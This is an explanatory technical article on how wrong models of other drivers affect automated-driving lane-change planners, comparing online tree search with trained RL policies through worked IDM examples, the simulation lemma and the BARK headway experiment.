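# Wrong models of other road users in automated driving: effects on search-based planners and on trained policies

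## How automated cars use assumptions about other traffic

In automated driving, software steers, accelerates and brakes a road vehicle using data from cameras, radar and other sensors. The planner is the part of that software that chooses maneuvers. A good choice depends on what other road users do next, because a gap that is open now may close within two seconds. Sensors can measure a nearby car's position and speed, but not what its driver is about to do. Engineers therefore use a traffic model, which is any rule, formula or neural network that computes the next movements of other road users from the present situation. They call the automated car whose decisions they are studying the ego vehicle.

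Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 50 km/h in the right lane of a city street and has to reach the left lane before a turn. One car in the left lane is slightly ahead of it and another is slightly behind. Whether the ego vehicle can move into the gap between them depends mostly on the driver of the rear car, who may slow down, hold speed or close the gap.

A traffic model can affect this decision either while the car is driving or earlier, during training. In online search, the planner uses the model on the road. It simulates several candidate maneuvers, with the model moving the other cars, and picks the one with the best simulated outcome. A trained policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps the current situation straight to an action. If its developers train it in a simulator, the traffic model used there influences what the policy learns. Bernhard, Esterle and colleagues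 (2020) draw the same contrast in *BARK*, which describes an open-source driving simulator. They write that search depends on the accuracy of its prediction model, while a learned policy needs no such model on the road but does need a training environment beforehand.

### The lane change as a decision problem

Both approaches use the same four terms. The state is everything about the present that affects what happens next. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020) study freeway lane changes in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, and their state includes the position and velocity of every car and a set of numbers describing how each driver behaves. An action is something the ego vehicle can do in one time step, such as accelerate, brake or start moving sideways. The reward is a score for each step. In the lane change, it might be positive for reaching the left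 lane and negative for forcing anyone to brake hard. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state.

The value of a state is the total reward that the ego vehicle can expect from there on if it follows a given policy:

V = expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Computing the expected sum requires the probability of each next state given the current state and the action. Most of the uncertainty about the next state comes from the behavior of other drivers, so these probabilities depend on the traffic model. Changing that model changes the values, even if the road, the cars and the reward stay the same.

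### Searching while driving

In online search, the planner usually looks ahead from the current state to a fixed horizon, carries out only the first action of the best plan, observes the new state and plans again (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). This takes computing time at every step, but it fits the action to the current situation and does not rely on how well a previously learned policy generalizes to it.

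Even a short horizon contains far too many possible futures to examine them all. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) examines a sample, and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. It builds a tree whose nodes are states and whose branches are actions, and it repeats four steps:

1. Selection. Starting from the present state, the search follows branches that it has already explored until it reaches the edge of the tree.
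2. Expansion. It tries an action there and adds the resulting state as a new node. To work out that state, it needs the traffic model: if the ego vehicle starts to move left, where is the rear car a moment later?
3. Rollout. From the new node it plays the scene forward quickly, without adding each state to the tree. In the single-agent version that Bernhard and colleagues implemented, the ego vehicle acts at random during this step, while the other cars follow whichever behavior model the user has assigned to them.
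4. Backpropagation. The search passes the score of that imagined future back up the branches it came along, and updates the average score and the number of visits for each.

The selection step needs a rule for dividing effort between actions that have scored well and actions that the search has hardly tried. The most common one, as Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, explain, tries every action once and after that picks the action with the highest value of

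Q + C × √(ln N / n)

where Q is the action's average score so far, N is the number of visits to the state, n is the number of times the search has tried this action there, and C sets the weight on exploration. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, that C is √2, and that after 100 visits "change lanes now" has an average of 0.7 over 60 tries, "hold speed" has 0.6 over 30, and "brake and wait" has 0.5 over 10. The formula gives about 1.09, 1.15 and 1.46. The search therefore tries braking next, although braking has the worst average, because ten tries are thin evidence. Designers can stop the process at any time and take the action with the best average. More iterations make that average more reliable as an estimate of what happens in the model's traffic. They do nothing to make the model's traffic resemble the street.

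### Training before driving

Reinforcement learning (RL) does this work earlier, during training. The developer fills a simulated road with cars that follow a traffic model and puts an untrained policy in charge of the ego vehicle. The policy's first attempts are close to random. After each action the simulator returns a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to high total rewards more likely. Each attempt ends when the ego vehicle reaches the left lane, crashes or runs out of time, and then another begins. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, write that such training needs millions of interactions, which explains the heavy reliance on simulators.

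After training, the car runs without the simulator, and the simulated drivers affect it only through the network's weights. A policy trained this way need not contain a separate forecast of the rear driver that an engineer could read or replace.

Imitation learning, by contrast, uses recordings of human driving. In its simplest form, behavior cloning, the training algorithm adjusts the policy until its actions match those of the recorded driver in the same states. This requires neither a reward nor simulated traffic. However, a small error can take the policy into a state that no recorded driver was in, where it is likely to err again. Rahmani and colleagues describe how such errors compound.

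Some systems combine search with a trained policy. Murphy's example is AlphaZero, a program for chess, Go and shogi in which a network trained by self-play (practice against copies of itself) suggests moves and scores positions for a tree search. A driving system with this design can take in assumptions about traffic through both its training and its search.

### The usual traffic model

Much of the research uses one formula for other cars, both inside planners and inside simulators. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, devised the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It sets a car's acceleration from its own speed, the gap to the car ahead and the difference between the two cars' speeds:

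acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (g/s)²]

g = s₀ + vT + v × Δv / (2√(ab))

In the first line, v is the car's speed, v₀ is the speed its driver would choose on an empty road, and a is the maximum acceleration. The exponent δ, which Treiber and colleagues set to 4, controls how acceleration decreases as the car nears v₀. The last term represents braking and grows quickly once s, the actual bumper-to-bumper gap, falls below g, the gap the driver wants.

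The second line gives the desired gap. It adds vT to s₀, the distance kept in standing traffic. T is the time headway, the number of seconds the driver tries to keep behind the car in front. The final term applies when the two cars' speeds differ. In that term, Δv is the rate at which the car is approaching the one ahead, and b is the deceleration the driver finds comfortable.

Treiber and colleagues used a headway of 1.6 seconds, an a of 0.73 m/s² and a b of 1.67 m/s². With these values and an s₀ of 2 meters, a driver at 50 km/h wants a gap of about 24 meters to a car moving at the same speed. If the driver is closing in at 5 m/s, the wanted gap rises to about 56 meters. If the ego vehicle instead cuts in 10 meters ahead at equal speed, on a street where the driver would like to do 60 km/h, the formula yields braking of about 3.9 m/s², more than twice the comfortable level. Shortening only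 the headway, to 1 second, reduces the braking to about 1.5 m/s², so the predicted response depends strongly on a parameter that no sensor can read directly.

Ten years later, in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator* (2010), Treiber, one of the model's three developers, and Kesting listed that sharp reaction among its imperfections. They write that IDM drivers overreact to the very small gaps that a cut-in can produce. The formula also prevents collisions in ordinary following, because cars brake as hard as they must when the situation becomes critical. This is convenient for studying traffic jams, but it is an optimistic assumption about the driver behind.

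IDM's larger omissions come from its purpose, which is to describe cars in a single lane. Its only input about other traffic is the vehicle directly ahead. If the ego vehicle is waiting in the right lane with its indicator on, a left-lane driver who follows IDM does not respond, because the formula has no term for adjacent lanes. Bernhard and colleagues add that the model cannot handle lane changes or intersections.

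For lane changes, simulators usually add a second rule called MOBIL, short for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes". It uses IDM to compute what each affected car's acceleration would be before and after the change, and then applies two tests. The safety test forbids the change if the new follower, the car that would end up behind, had to brake harder than a set limit. With a typical limit of 4 m/s², the 10-meter cut-in above would just pass. The incentive test asks whether the change is worthwhile:

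own gain + p × (new follower's gain + old follower's gain) > threshold

Each gain is the car's acceleration after the lane change minus its acceleration before, so a car that has to brake has a negative gain. The politeness factor p weights the neighbors' gains and losses. At 0 the driver ignores them in this test, and at 1 they count as much as the driver's own. The threshold prevents lane changes that bring only a trivial benefit. According to *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (2008), the safety test rules out crashes from lane changes as long as the car-following model is itself crash-free. Treiber and Kesting deliberately left out the preparation that precedes a real lane change, including much of what human drivers do to negotiate a gap, such as edging over or slowing down to let someone in.

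### Traffic in tests

Before a planner drives on a public road, engineers test it in simulation, where they also have to choose how the other cars move. The simplest method is log replay, in which each surrounding car repeats the path that a real car once took. These movements are human, but they do not respond to the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle changes lanes where the recorded driver did not, the car behind drives on as if the lane were empty. In reactive traffic, the other cars respond to the ego vehicle. *Driving is a Game* (2025) uses both kinds of traffic on nuPlan, a planning benchmark built from recorded driving. The non-reactive cars replay the recordings, and the reactive cars either follow IDM along their lanes or are controlled by a neural network trained on human driving.

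Log replay can make a planner look either worse or better than it is. A replayed car may run into an ego vehicle for which any real driver would have braked. Replay may also hide the effects of rude driving, since a maneuver that would have made a human driver swerve has no effect on a recording. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) calls this failure to respond the "reactivity gap". Some researchers still prefer replay for tests because, as *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) argues, results with reactive cars depend on both the quality of the ego vehicle's driving and the quality of the model that moves the others, whereas a recording is the same for every planner.

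Tests also differ in whether the ego vehicle acts on the planner's decisions. In an open-loop test, the planner proposes a path for each recorded situation, and the tester measures how far that path lies from the one the human driver took. The next situation comes from the recording, whatever the planner chose. In a closed-loop test, the ego vehicle carries out each decision, which affects the situations it faces next. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) treats closed-loop tests as the more faithful measure, because drivers on a real road also face situations that follow from their own earlier actions and errors. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that open-loop scores often penalize a sensible maneuver merely because the recorded driver chose another.

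A closed-loop test can use traffic that does not react to the ego vehicle. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the ego vehicle drives freely among cars that follow their recorded paths, so its actions change its own position and view but not the other cars' behavior. Bernhard and colleagues called inserting a planner into recorded traffic an "open-loop simulation", while nuPlan's users call it "non-reactive" closed-loop simulation.

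### Two kinds of mismatch

Suppose a traffic model assumes that every driver keeps a headway of 1.6 seconds, but the driver behind the gap keeps 1 second. A planner that searches with this model has an internal model error, because the traffic in its search differs from the traffic around the car. A policy trained in the same simulated traffic has a train-test mismatch, because the traffic it meets after training differs from the traffic it practiced in. Engineers can inspect and replace the planner's traffic model, whereas the policy's wrong assumption is spread through the weights of a network.

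In experiments, researchers often simulate the traffic around the ego vehicle as well. They know exactly how much the vehicle's model of traffic differs from the model that generates the traffic, because they chose both, but this does not measure how much the vehicle's model differs from real drivers.

Even if the model of the other driver is perfect, a lane change can end in a collision because of a sensor error or an error about the ego vehicle's own physics. With a sensor error, the system is wrong about where other cars are now. It may place the rear car 15 meters back when it is 10 meters back, or miss it altogether. With an error about the ego vehicle's physics, the system is wrong about how the car responds to commands. On a wet road, for instance, the car may accelerate into the gap more slowly than the planner calculated.

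Experiments can be designed to separate these causes. Sunberg and Kochenderfer give their planner the exact position and velocity of every car and hide only the numbers that describe each driver's behavior, which removes sensor error from the comparison. In the simulator of Bernhard and colleagues, the user can change the behavior that a planner attributes to other drivers without adding sensor noise, and a separate component determines how accurately a car carries out its plan. The causes are harder to separate on public roads. If the perception software labels a cyclist as a car, the planner will probably also apply the wrong traffic model, so the sensing error leads to a wrong forecast.

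## How a wrong assumption about other drivers becomes a wrong maneuver

One wrong number in a traffic model can reverse its prediction of what the driver behind a gap will do. The hypothetical example below applies two headways from a test by Bernhard and colleagues, 3 seconds and 0.6 seconds, to the lane change described earlier.

### A gap that opens only in the model

Two cars in the left lane are driving at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) with 25 meters between them. The front car holds its speed. The rear driver follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) with a desired speed of 60 km/h, a minimum gap of 2 meters and an exponent of 4. Maximum acceleration and comfortable braking are both 1.7 m/s².

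Since the two cars start at equal speed, the gap the driver wants is 2 meters plus speed times headway. With a headway of 3 seconds that comes to 43.7 meters, and the formula yields

1.7 × [1 − (50/60)⁴ − (43.7/25)²] = −4.3 m/s²

which is hard braking. With a headway of 0.6 seconds the driver wants only 10.3 meters:

1.7 × [1 − (50/60)⁴ − (10.3/25)²] = +0.6 m/s²

This driver speeds up. The driver in the first case brakes because the gap ahead is 25 meters and they want 44. They would drop back even if no one were waiting to move in, so the braking is not courtesy.

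Stepping the formula forward in time gives the following:

| Time | Gap, 3 s headway | Rear car's speed | Gap, 0.6 s headway | Rear car's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 25.0 m | 50 km/h | 25.0 m | 50 km/h |
| 1 s | 26.3 m | 42 km/h | 24.8 m | 52 km/h |
| 2 s | 28.7 m | 41 km/h | 24.2 m | 52 km/h |
| 3 s | 31.4 m | 41 km/h | 23.4 m | 53 km/h |
| 4 s | 33.9 m | 41 km/h | 22.6 m | 53 km/h |

The ego vehicle is in the right lane. It is 5 meters long, drives at a steady 50 km/h with its front bumper 10 meters behind the front car, and needs 3 seconds to cross into the left lane. Its planner assumes that the rear car's driver keeps a headway of 3 seconds, but the driver actually keeps 0.6 seconds. The search predicts that the ego vehicle will arrive with 16 meters of free road behind it and the rear car falling back at 2.6 m/s. Instead, it arrives with 8 meters behind it and the rear car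 closing in at 0.8 m/s.

A safety check inside the planner does not help if it relies on the same model. Suppose the planner rejects any lane change that would make the rear driver brake harder than 4 m/s², the typical limit in MOBIL. The model predicts that the rear driver will brake at 3.3 m/s², so the lane change passes. IDM gives 4.2 m/s² for the real driver, so the check should have rejected it.

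Replanning does not fix this error, because it updates the rear car's position and speed to their true values at every step but leaves the assumed headway unchanged. After one second the rear car is slightly closer and slightly faster, so a model with a 3-second headway now predicts braking of 5.3 m/s². After two seconds it predicts 6.2 m/s². Each new forecast therefore shows the gap about to open. Depending on its reward, the planner may act on that forecast and move in, or it may wait alongside the gap until it misses the turn.

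The opposite mistake causes delay rather than danger. A planner that assumes drivers follow 0.6 seconds behind the car ahead, when they actually keep 3 seconds, predicts that the gap will shrink and abandons an easy lane change.

### How much a wrong model can cost

The example has one wrong parameter and one maneuver. The simulation lemma covers the general case and bounds how much reward a decision-maker can lose through errors in its model. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the original version in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* to find out how accurately an algorithm must estimate an unknown environment for the returns it computes from that estimate to be reliable.

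The version below measures model error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Let ε be the largest such distance, over all states and actions, between the model's next-state distribution and the real one. The reward at each step lies between 0 and R, so no value can exceed R/(1 − γ).

Take any fixed policy, and let V(s) be its value in real traffic and V̂(s) its value in the model. The immediate reward is the same in both, so the difference comes entirely from the next state:

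V(s) − V̂(s) = γ × [average of V under real probabilities − average of V under model probabilities] + γ × [average of (V − V̂) under model probabilities]

In the first bracket the values are the same and only the probabilities differ, so it is at most ε × R/(1 − γ). The second bracket is at most D, the largest difference between V and V̂ in any state. Therefore D ≤ γεR/(1 − γ) + γD, and solving for D gives

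D ≤ γεR/(1 − γ)²

This bounds the error in judging one policy. A planner also uses the model to choose its policy, and Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out why that doubles the bound. Call the best policy in real traffic A and the best policy in the model B. The loss from driving by B is A's real value minus B's real value. In the worst case the model underrates A by D and overrates B by D, and B then looks at least as good as A although it is worse by 2D. It cannot be worse by more than that, or the model would have ranked A first. So

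loss ≤ 2γεR/(1 − γ)²

If R is 1 and γ is 0.95, the highest possible value is 20. If the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability in any step, the bound is 2 × 0.95 × 0.01 / 0.0025 = 7.6, so by this bound the loss could be as much as 38% of the highest possible value. Above an error of about 2.6%, the bound exceeds 20 and no longer provides any information about the loss.

Real losses are usually far smaller. The proof assumes that the model errs by the full ε in every state, that every error moves probability between the best and worst possible futures, and that all the errors favor the wrong decision. In traffic, an error about a car two lanes away may change nothing. An error about the rear driver is also harmless if the same maneuver still ranks highest.

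Lobel and Parr found that the algebra in the standard proof also makes the bound looser than necessary. The proof adds a new error of ε at every step, even after the imagined and real futures have diverged, so over a long horizon it counts more than 100% of the probability as misplaced. They instead track how much the two distributions still overlap, which is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ after t steps. For a fixed policy, this produces a bound that a simple two-state example reaches. Doubling it to account for the choice of policy gives about 6.4 in the case above, compared with 7.6 from the lemma. A bound of 6.4 out of 20 is still large for a one-percent error.

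The bigger problem for driving is that the lemma measures error by total variation distance. Both versions of the rear driver in the example are deterministic, so each headway leads to exactly one next speed. Because the two versions give different speeds, their distributions do not overlap, which makes ε equal to 1 and the bound 760, even though the maximum possible is 20. ε would be 1 whether the forecast was off by 10 centimeters or 10 meters. The lemma is useful for showing how the effect of an error can build up over time, but it does not estimate how badly a particular car will drive.

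### Why perfect search and perfect training agree

The lemma holds whether the decision-maker found the best policy in the model by searching on the road or by training beforehand.

Suppose a planner and a trained policy use the same wrong traffic model, the same reward and the same information about the present. In that model, each action in each state has an optimal value Q:

Q(state, action) = immediate reward + γ × average over next states of the best Q available there

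The equation has exactly one solution. A search with unlimited time computes it by expanding the right-hand side as far ahead as necessary, while training reaches it by adjusting estimates until the two sides agree everywhere. The planner and the trained policy then choose the action with the highest Q, so they act the same way in every state, except possibly when actions tie. If merging in front of the rear car is the best action in 3-second traffic, both will merge and have 8 meters behind them instead of the 16 the model predicted.

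Both halves of this argument have proofs. For search, *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm* shows that a planner can find a near-optimal action in a model by drawing enough random samples from it. For training, Kearns and Singh, in *Finite-Sample Convergence Rates for Q-Learning and Indirect Algorithms*, cite the guarantee for Q-learning, an RL algorithm that estimates Q directly from experience. Its estimates converge to the optimal values if the learner visits every state infinitely often. They also compare Q-learning with estimating a model first and then planning in it, and show that both converge rather quickly to the optimal policy.

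*Certainty Equivalence*, a chapter of course notes on reinforcement learning, divides the shortfall of a learned policy into estimation error, which comes from not knowing the environment, and optimization error, which comes from not finding the best policy for the estimated environment. A planner and a policy with the same traffic model have the same estimation error. If one handles unfamiliar drivers better, then at least one of them is suboptimal in that model, or someone has changed the model.

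Whether search or training is more robust therefore depends on the particular imperfect planner and network being compared, and theory cannot settle the question in general.

### Limited depth and time

A planner that chooses among five actions every 0.2 seconds has 5¹⁵ possible action sequences, about 30 billion, for three seconds of driving. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm* shows that this exponential growth with the horizon is unavoidable without further assumptions. Planners therefore stop the search early and estimate the value of what follows.

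Planning over a shorter horizon can limit the harm from a wrong model. In the example, the predicted gap is wrong by 1.6 meters after one second, 4.6 after two and 8.0 after three. The wrongly predicted braking therefore has little effect on a plan that covers only one second, but a planner with that horizon cannot evaluate how a three-second maneuver ends. For a fixed number of steps H without discounting, the simulation lemma bounds the loss by εR × H(H − 1). For an error of 1%, that allows a loss of up to 9% of the maximum total reward over 10 steps and 29% over 30.

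*Heterogeneous Decision Making in Mixed Traffic* (Wang, Fang and Zhang, 2025) analyzes this trade-off for an automated car that meets one human driver. The driver has bounded rationality, meaning they plan only a short way ahead and choose actions somewhat worse than the best available. The car does not know how the driver deviates from the best actions, so its forecast of each human action has a random error with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The car uses these forecasts to plan L steps ahead and adds a learned estimate of the value of everything after that.

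The quantity they bound is the car's regret, which is the value of the best response to what the human actually does minus the value of what the car does. In simplified form, with one-dimensional actions, the bound for a single decision is

γᴸ × (error of the value estimate) + sum over l = 1 to L of (Vmax + l × Rmax) × γˡ × √(k²μ² + kσ²), with k = l(l + 1)/2

Vmax and Rmax are the highest possible value and reward. A longer lookahead shrinks the first term, because the learned estimate matters less, but increases the second, because forecast errors accumulate. As the lookahead grows, k rises from 1 to 3, 6 and then 10. The average error μ is multiplied by k, but the random scatter σ only by the square root of k, so errors that always go in the same direction, such as those from a wrong headway, do more damage than random ones.

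Wang and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, which says that optimizing too hard for a proxy eventually harms the real goal. Here the proxy is the reward a planner would get if humans behaved as predicted, and more lookahead optimizes it harder. They write that a longer horizon helps up to a critical point and then hurts. Their formula matches this description when forecasts are good. With μ and σ both at 0.01 and everything else at its default value, the bound falls from 10 with no lookahead to 6.9 with four steps, and then rises again. With their default forecast errors (μ = 1.8, σ = 1), however, the bound is 28 for one step and 76 for two, so lookahead never improves it.

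Those last figures also exceed 10, which is Vmax and therefore the most the car could lose. The paper's numerical results are plots of such bounds for chosen parameters, not driving tests. They support the idea that the best lookahead depends on how good the forecasts are, but they don't support any specific lookahead in seconds.

Experiments with learned models on simulated control tasks show the same pattern in actual returns. *HaM-World* (2026) varied the planning horizon on four tasks, and the best horizon on each was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, returns on three of the four were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the system's usual 6 steps, with at least three times as much computation.

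### Situations that training never produced

A trained policy has a different weakness because its training visits only the states that the simulated traffic produces. The equivalence argument, however, covers every state, and the guarantee for Q-learning requires the learner to visit every state repeatedly.

Behind a car driving at a steady 50 km/h, an IDM driver with a 3-second headway settles at a gap of 61 meters, while one with a 0.6-second headway settles at 14 meters. A policy trained only in settled traffic with the 3-second headway has seen few 14-meter gaps and few cars tailgating it after a merge. When it meets them on the road, its learned expectations about the rear driver are wrong. Its network is also extrapolating from dissimilar situations, with unintended results that may be better or worse than the optimum under the assumed driver model.

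A search-based planner has no direct counterpart to this problem when its traffic model is a formula. IDM uses the same equation to compute an acceleration for a 14-meter gap as for a 61-meter one. The result may be wrong, but an engineer can calculate the error beforehand. A planner that searches with a neural network as its traffic model loses this advantage, because some situations are rare in that network's training data too.

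### Changing the model without retraining

If engineers discover that local drivers keep a 0.6-second gap, they can correct a search-based planner by changing one parameter, but they would have to retrain a policy.

The planner can make the correction itself by comparing its forecasts with observed behavior. In the example, the model predicts that the rear car will brake at 4.3 m/s², but the car accelerates at 0.6 m/s². If the other parameters are known, IDM can be solved for the headway from a single precise measurement of that acceleration. In practice they are not known, and a driver with a desired speed of 70 km/h and a headway of 1 second would accelerate at the same rate, so the planner needs to observe the car for longer or allow for several kinds of driver.

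This is an advantage only for planners that use it. A planner that searches with a fixed headway for years is no more adaptable than a network with frozen weights. A trained policy can also learn to respond differently to different drivers if it receives the last few seconds of traffic as input and its training traffic included such drivers.

### Optimizers prefer what the model overrates

Search and training both aim to find the action with the highest predicted value, which may rank first because it is good or because the model overrates it. Suppose that several maneuvers are all worth 10 points and that the model's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average about 11.2 with 5 maneuvers, 12.2 with 50 and 13.2 with 1,000, even though the chosen maneuver is still worth only 10.

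Errors in traffic models are not random, which can make matters worse. Assuming too long a headway raises the predicted value of maneuvers that depend on the rear driver braking, but not of staying in the right lane. This makes the optimizer more likely to choose a maneuver whose value the model overestimates.

When a planner searches with a learned model, the model's errors can lead it to choose a bad plan. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that such a planner can try any sequence of actions, so it often settles on sequences unlike those in the model's training data. The model's errors are large for these sequences and accumulate as the planner forecasts further ahead. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measured how often two common planning methods ended in plans that exploit the model's errors, and found rates as high as 52%.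 Limiting the actions to their permitted range reduced that rate to 37%.

Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) found in tests that an accurate model is not enough to solve the problem. They reported this in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML.

An accurate model alone is not enough for a search to succeed. In one example, an agent with a perfect model stands at the start of a chain. At each step, one of ten actions moves it forward and the other nine end the attempt with no reward. A search that tries 1,000 random action sequences has a 63% chance of finding a successful one if it looks 3 steps ahead, but only a one in ten million chance at 10 steps. This failure comes more from blind sampling than from search as such, and real planners use a learned policy to suggest promising actions.

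The main experiment compared two learning systems, MR.Q and TD-MPC2, on simulated bodies that had to stand, walk, run or hop. The two learn similar models of their environment, but only TD-MPC2 normally searches. Chang and colleagues added the same search to MR.Q, looking three steps ahead, and removed it from TD-MPC2. Search improved TD-MPC2 on 12 of 17 tasks and made MR.Q worse on 16 of 17. On the task of keeping a humanoid upright, scored on a 1,000-point scale, search raised TD-MPC2's score by 234 points and lowered MR.Q's by 757, even though MR.Q's predictions of total reward on that task were off by an average of 4 points, compared with 41 for TD-MPC2.

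The cause was the value function, the network that estimates all reward beyond the third step. It is trained on the assumption that the policy network will choose the later actions, but the data come from a search that chooses differently. Its estimates become unreliable for actions on which it has had little training, and the search selects the actions it overestimates. Chang and colleagues compared the estimates with the rewards that followed and found that adding search to MR.Q caused substantial overestimation in nearly every environment. Search helped MR.Q on only one task, which also had the least overestimation.

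The remedy was to train ten value functions and always use the lowest estimate, so an action gets a high value only if all ten estimates are high. On one group of five tasks, where 1 is the score of an older standard algorithm, MR.Q scored 1.46 without search, 0.67 with search, and 1.54 with search and the ten value functions. On another group of 28 tasks, search with the ten value functions scored 0.81, slightly below MR.Q's 0.84 without search.

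These experiments included no other road users, and the models were learned networks, not traffic formulas. How far the finding applies to driving depends on the planner's design. An AlphaZero-style system, whose search relies on a network's scores, is prone to the same overestimation. A tree search that simulates each future to the end of the maneuver doesn't rely on such a network, but it can still overestimate because it picks the best of many noisy averages. In either design, overestimation adds to any errors in the traffic model, so adding search to a trained policy can make the car drive worse even where the forecasts of other drivers are good.

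## Tree search and reinforcement learning tested on the same changed drivers

Theory does not settle whether search or training copes better with unfamiliar drivers. In 2020, Bernhard and colleagues compared one tree search with one trained policy in the same lane change to demonstrate their simulator, BARK. They gave both the same assumption about other drivers, then changed those drivers by the same amounts.

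### One driver model in three roles

Every driver model in BARK, from IDM to a full tree search, takes in a description of the scene and returns a trajectory, which is a list of future positions and speeds. Because all the models share this interface, the same IDM code can drive the ego vehicle, move the cars around it, or forecast those cars inside a planner.

At each time step, the simulator gives every car its own copy of the scene, called its "observed world". The planner searches in the ego vehicle's copy, where the other cars have their true positions and speeds but follow whatever driver model the experimenter has assigned to them there. Once every car has chosen a trajectory, they all move simultaneously in the actual simulated world, under their actual driver models. A planner can therefore search with the wrong driver model in a scene that is otherwise correct.

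To give a trained policy the equivalent error, the experimenter trains it among drivers who keep a 3-second headway and tests it among drivers who keep a different one. The planner's model error and the policy's train-test mismatch can then be measured on the same scale, as the percentage by which the headway on the road differs from the one the planner assumed or the policy was trained on.

### Four sets of drivers

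The ego vehicle had to reach the left lane of a crowded city street within 6 seconds (30 steps of 0.2 seconds). Cars started 20 to 30 meters apart at 40 to 60 km/h, and every car except the ego vehicle followed IDM. In the unchanged set, the drivers kept a headway of 3 seconds, the same value used in the planner's forecasts and the policy's training. In three further sets, Bernhard and colleagues cut the headway by 20%, 40% and 80%. Each set had 600 scenarios.

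The planner used single-agent Monte Carlo tree search, with 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 iterations per decision. The policy came from soft actor-critic (SAC), an RL algorithm that trains a policy alongside networks that estimate the value of its actions. Training took six hours and ran for 120,000 episodes among the unchanged drivers, until the policy's results were stable.

The table below shows how these percentage cuts affect a driver's behavior. It applies IDM to a rear driver at 50 km/h, with a 25-meter gap to a car ahead moving at the same speed. The other parameters come from the worked example in the previous section.

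| Cut in headway | Headway | Gap the driver wants | Driver's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 s | 43.7 m | Brakes at 4.3 m/s² |
| 20% | 2.4 s | 35.3 m | Brakes at 2.5 m/s² |
| 40% | 1.8 s | 27.0 m | Brakes at 1.1 m/s² |
| 80% | 0.6 s | 10.3 m | Accelerates at 0.6 m/s² |

After the two smaller cuts in headway, the gap still opens, but more slowly than in the planner's model or the policy's training. After the largest cut, it closes. The change from opening to closing occurs at a headway of about 1.15 seconds, a cut of 62%, and the experiment tested no drivers near that value.

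### What happened when the drivers changed

Among unchanged drivers, the SAC policy reached the left lane more often than the tree search did at any of its three budgets. As the headway shrank, both methods collided more often, but the policy's collision rate rose faster. This is the study's main finding, and it fits the idea that a network makes mistakes in situations that were absent from its training traffic. Bernhard and colleagues did not test that explanation, which they could have done by training a second policy on a range of headways.

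With 2,000 iterations, the tree search often succeeded but also often crashed. With 4,000, it rarely crashed but frequently ran out of time. With 8,000, its success rate rose greatly and its collision rate rose slightly. Bernhard and colleagues explain that the smallest search misses the worst outcomes, so the car merges when it should not. The middle one finds those outcomes but no safe plan for reaching the left lane, so the car stays where it is, while the largest finds such plans.

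The search's random rollouts probably contribute to this, because they will often end in a crash after a lane change. A sound lane change therefore looks dangerous until the tree is deep enough for chosen actions to replace many of the random ones. The computation this takes grows exponentially with depth. If the ego vehicle has four actions per step, 2,000 iterations are enough to try every five-step sequence once, and 8,000 are enough for six steps, which extends complete coverage by 0.2 seconds. *TreeIRL* (2025), which describes a tree-search planner designed to run on a real car, identifies this exponential growth as the main obstacle to using the method on the road.

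The budget also complicates the comparison with RL. A wrong forecast about the left lane cannot harm a car that stays in the right lane. Suppose that one method attempts the merge in 90 of 100 scenarios and another in 30, and that shorter headways cause a crash in 10% of attempts. The first method's collision rate rises by 9 percentage points and the second's by 3, although each attempt is equally dangerous. The policy succeeded more often than the search to begin with, so it presumably attempted more merges, which may explain some of the faster rise in its collision rate. Collisions per attempted merge would have separated the effect of attempting more merges from the effect of handling the changed drivers worse.

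Shorter headways also make the task itself harder. Even a planner given the correct headway of 0.6 seconds would find fewer usable gaps within 6 seconds. No run tested such a planner, so the experiment cannot separate the harm done by a wrong forecast from the harm done by denser, less accommodating traffic. The increase in collisions therefore overstates the harm from the error alone. This does not obviously bias the comparison between the two methods, because both faced the same traffic.

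### How far the result carries

With 600 scenarios per set, the sampling error on a 10% collision rate is about 2.4 percentage points in either direction, which is a minor concern. A larger concern is that all the RL results come from a single trained network, and retraining can produce a policy that drives quite differently.

In another BARK experiment, Hart and Knoll (2020), in *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving*, also trained a policy with SAC for a merge, but among simulated drivers whose headways ranged from 1 to 5 seconds. After about twice as many training episodes as in the earlier test, the policy succeeded in 32% of attempts and crashed in 48%, without any deliberate change of drivers. The two policies are not directly comparable because the scenario, reward and traffic all differed. Still, the same algorithm in the same simulator produced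 a policy that beat tree search in one merge and one that crashed about half the time in another, so a single SAC policy can hardly represent RL in general.

The unchanged drivers' 3-second headway is also unusually long. Treiber and colleagues used 1.6 seconds for freeway traffic, and in later BARK experiments Bernhard drew simulated drivers' headways from a range of 0.5 to 2 seconds. By these figures, ordinary traffic is closer to the sets with cuts of 40% and 80%, so an engineer who treated the 3-second results as the normal case would expect too much from both methods.

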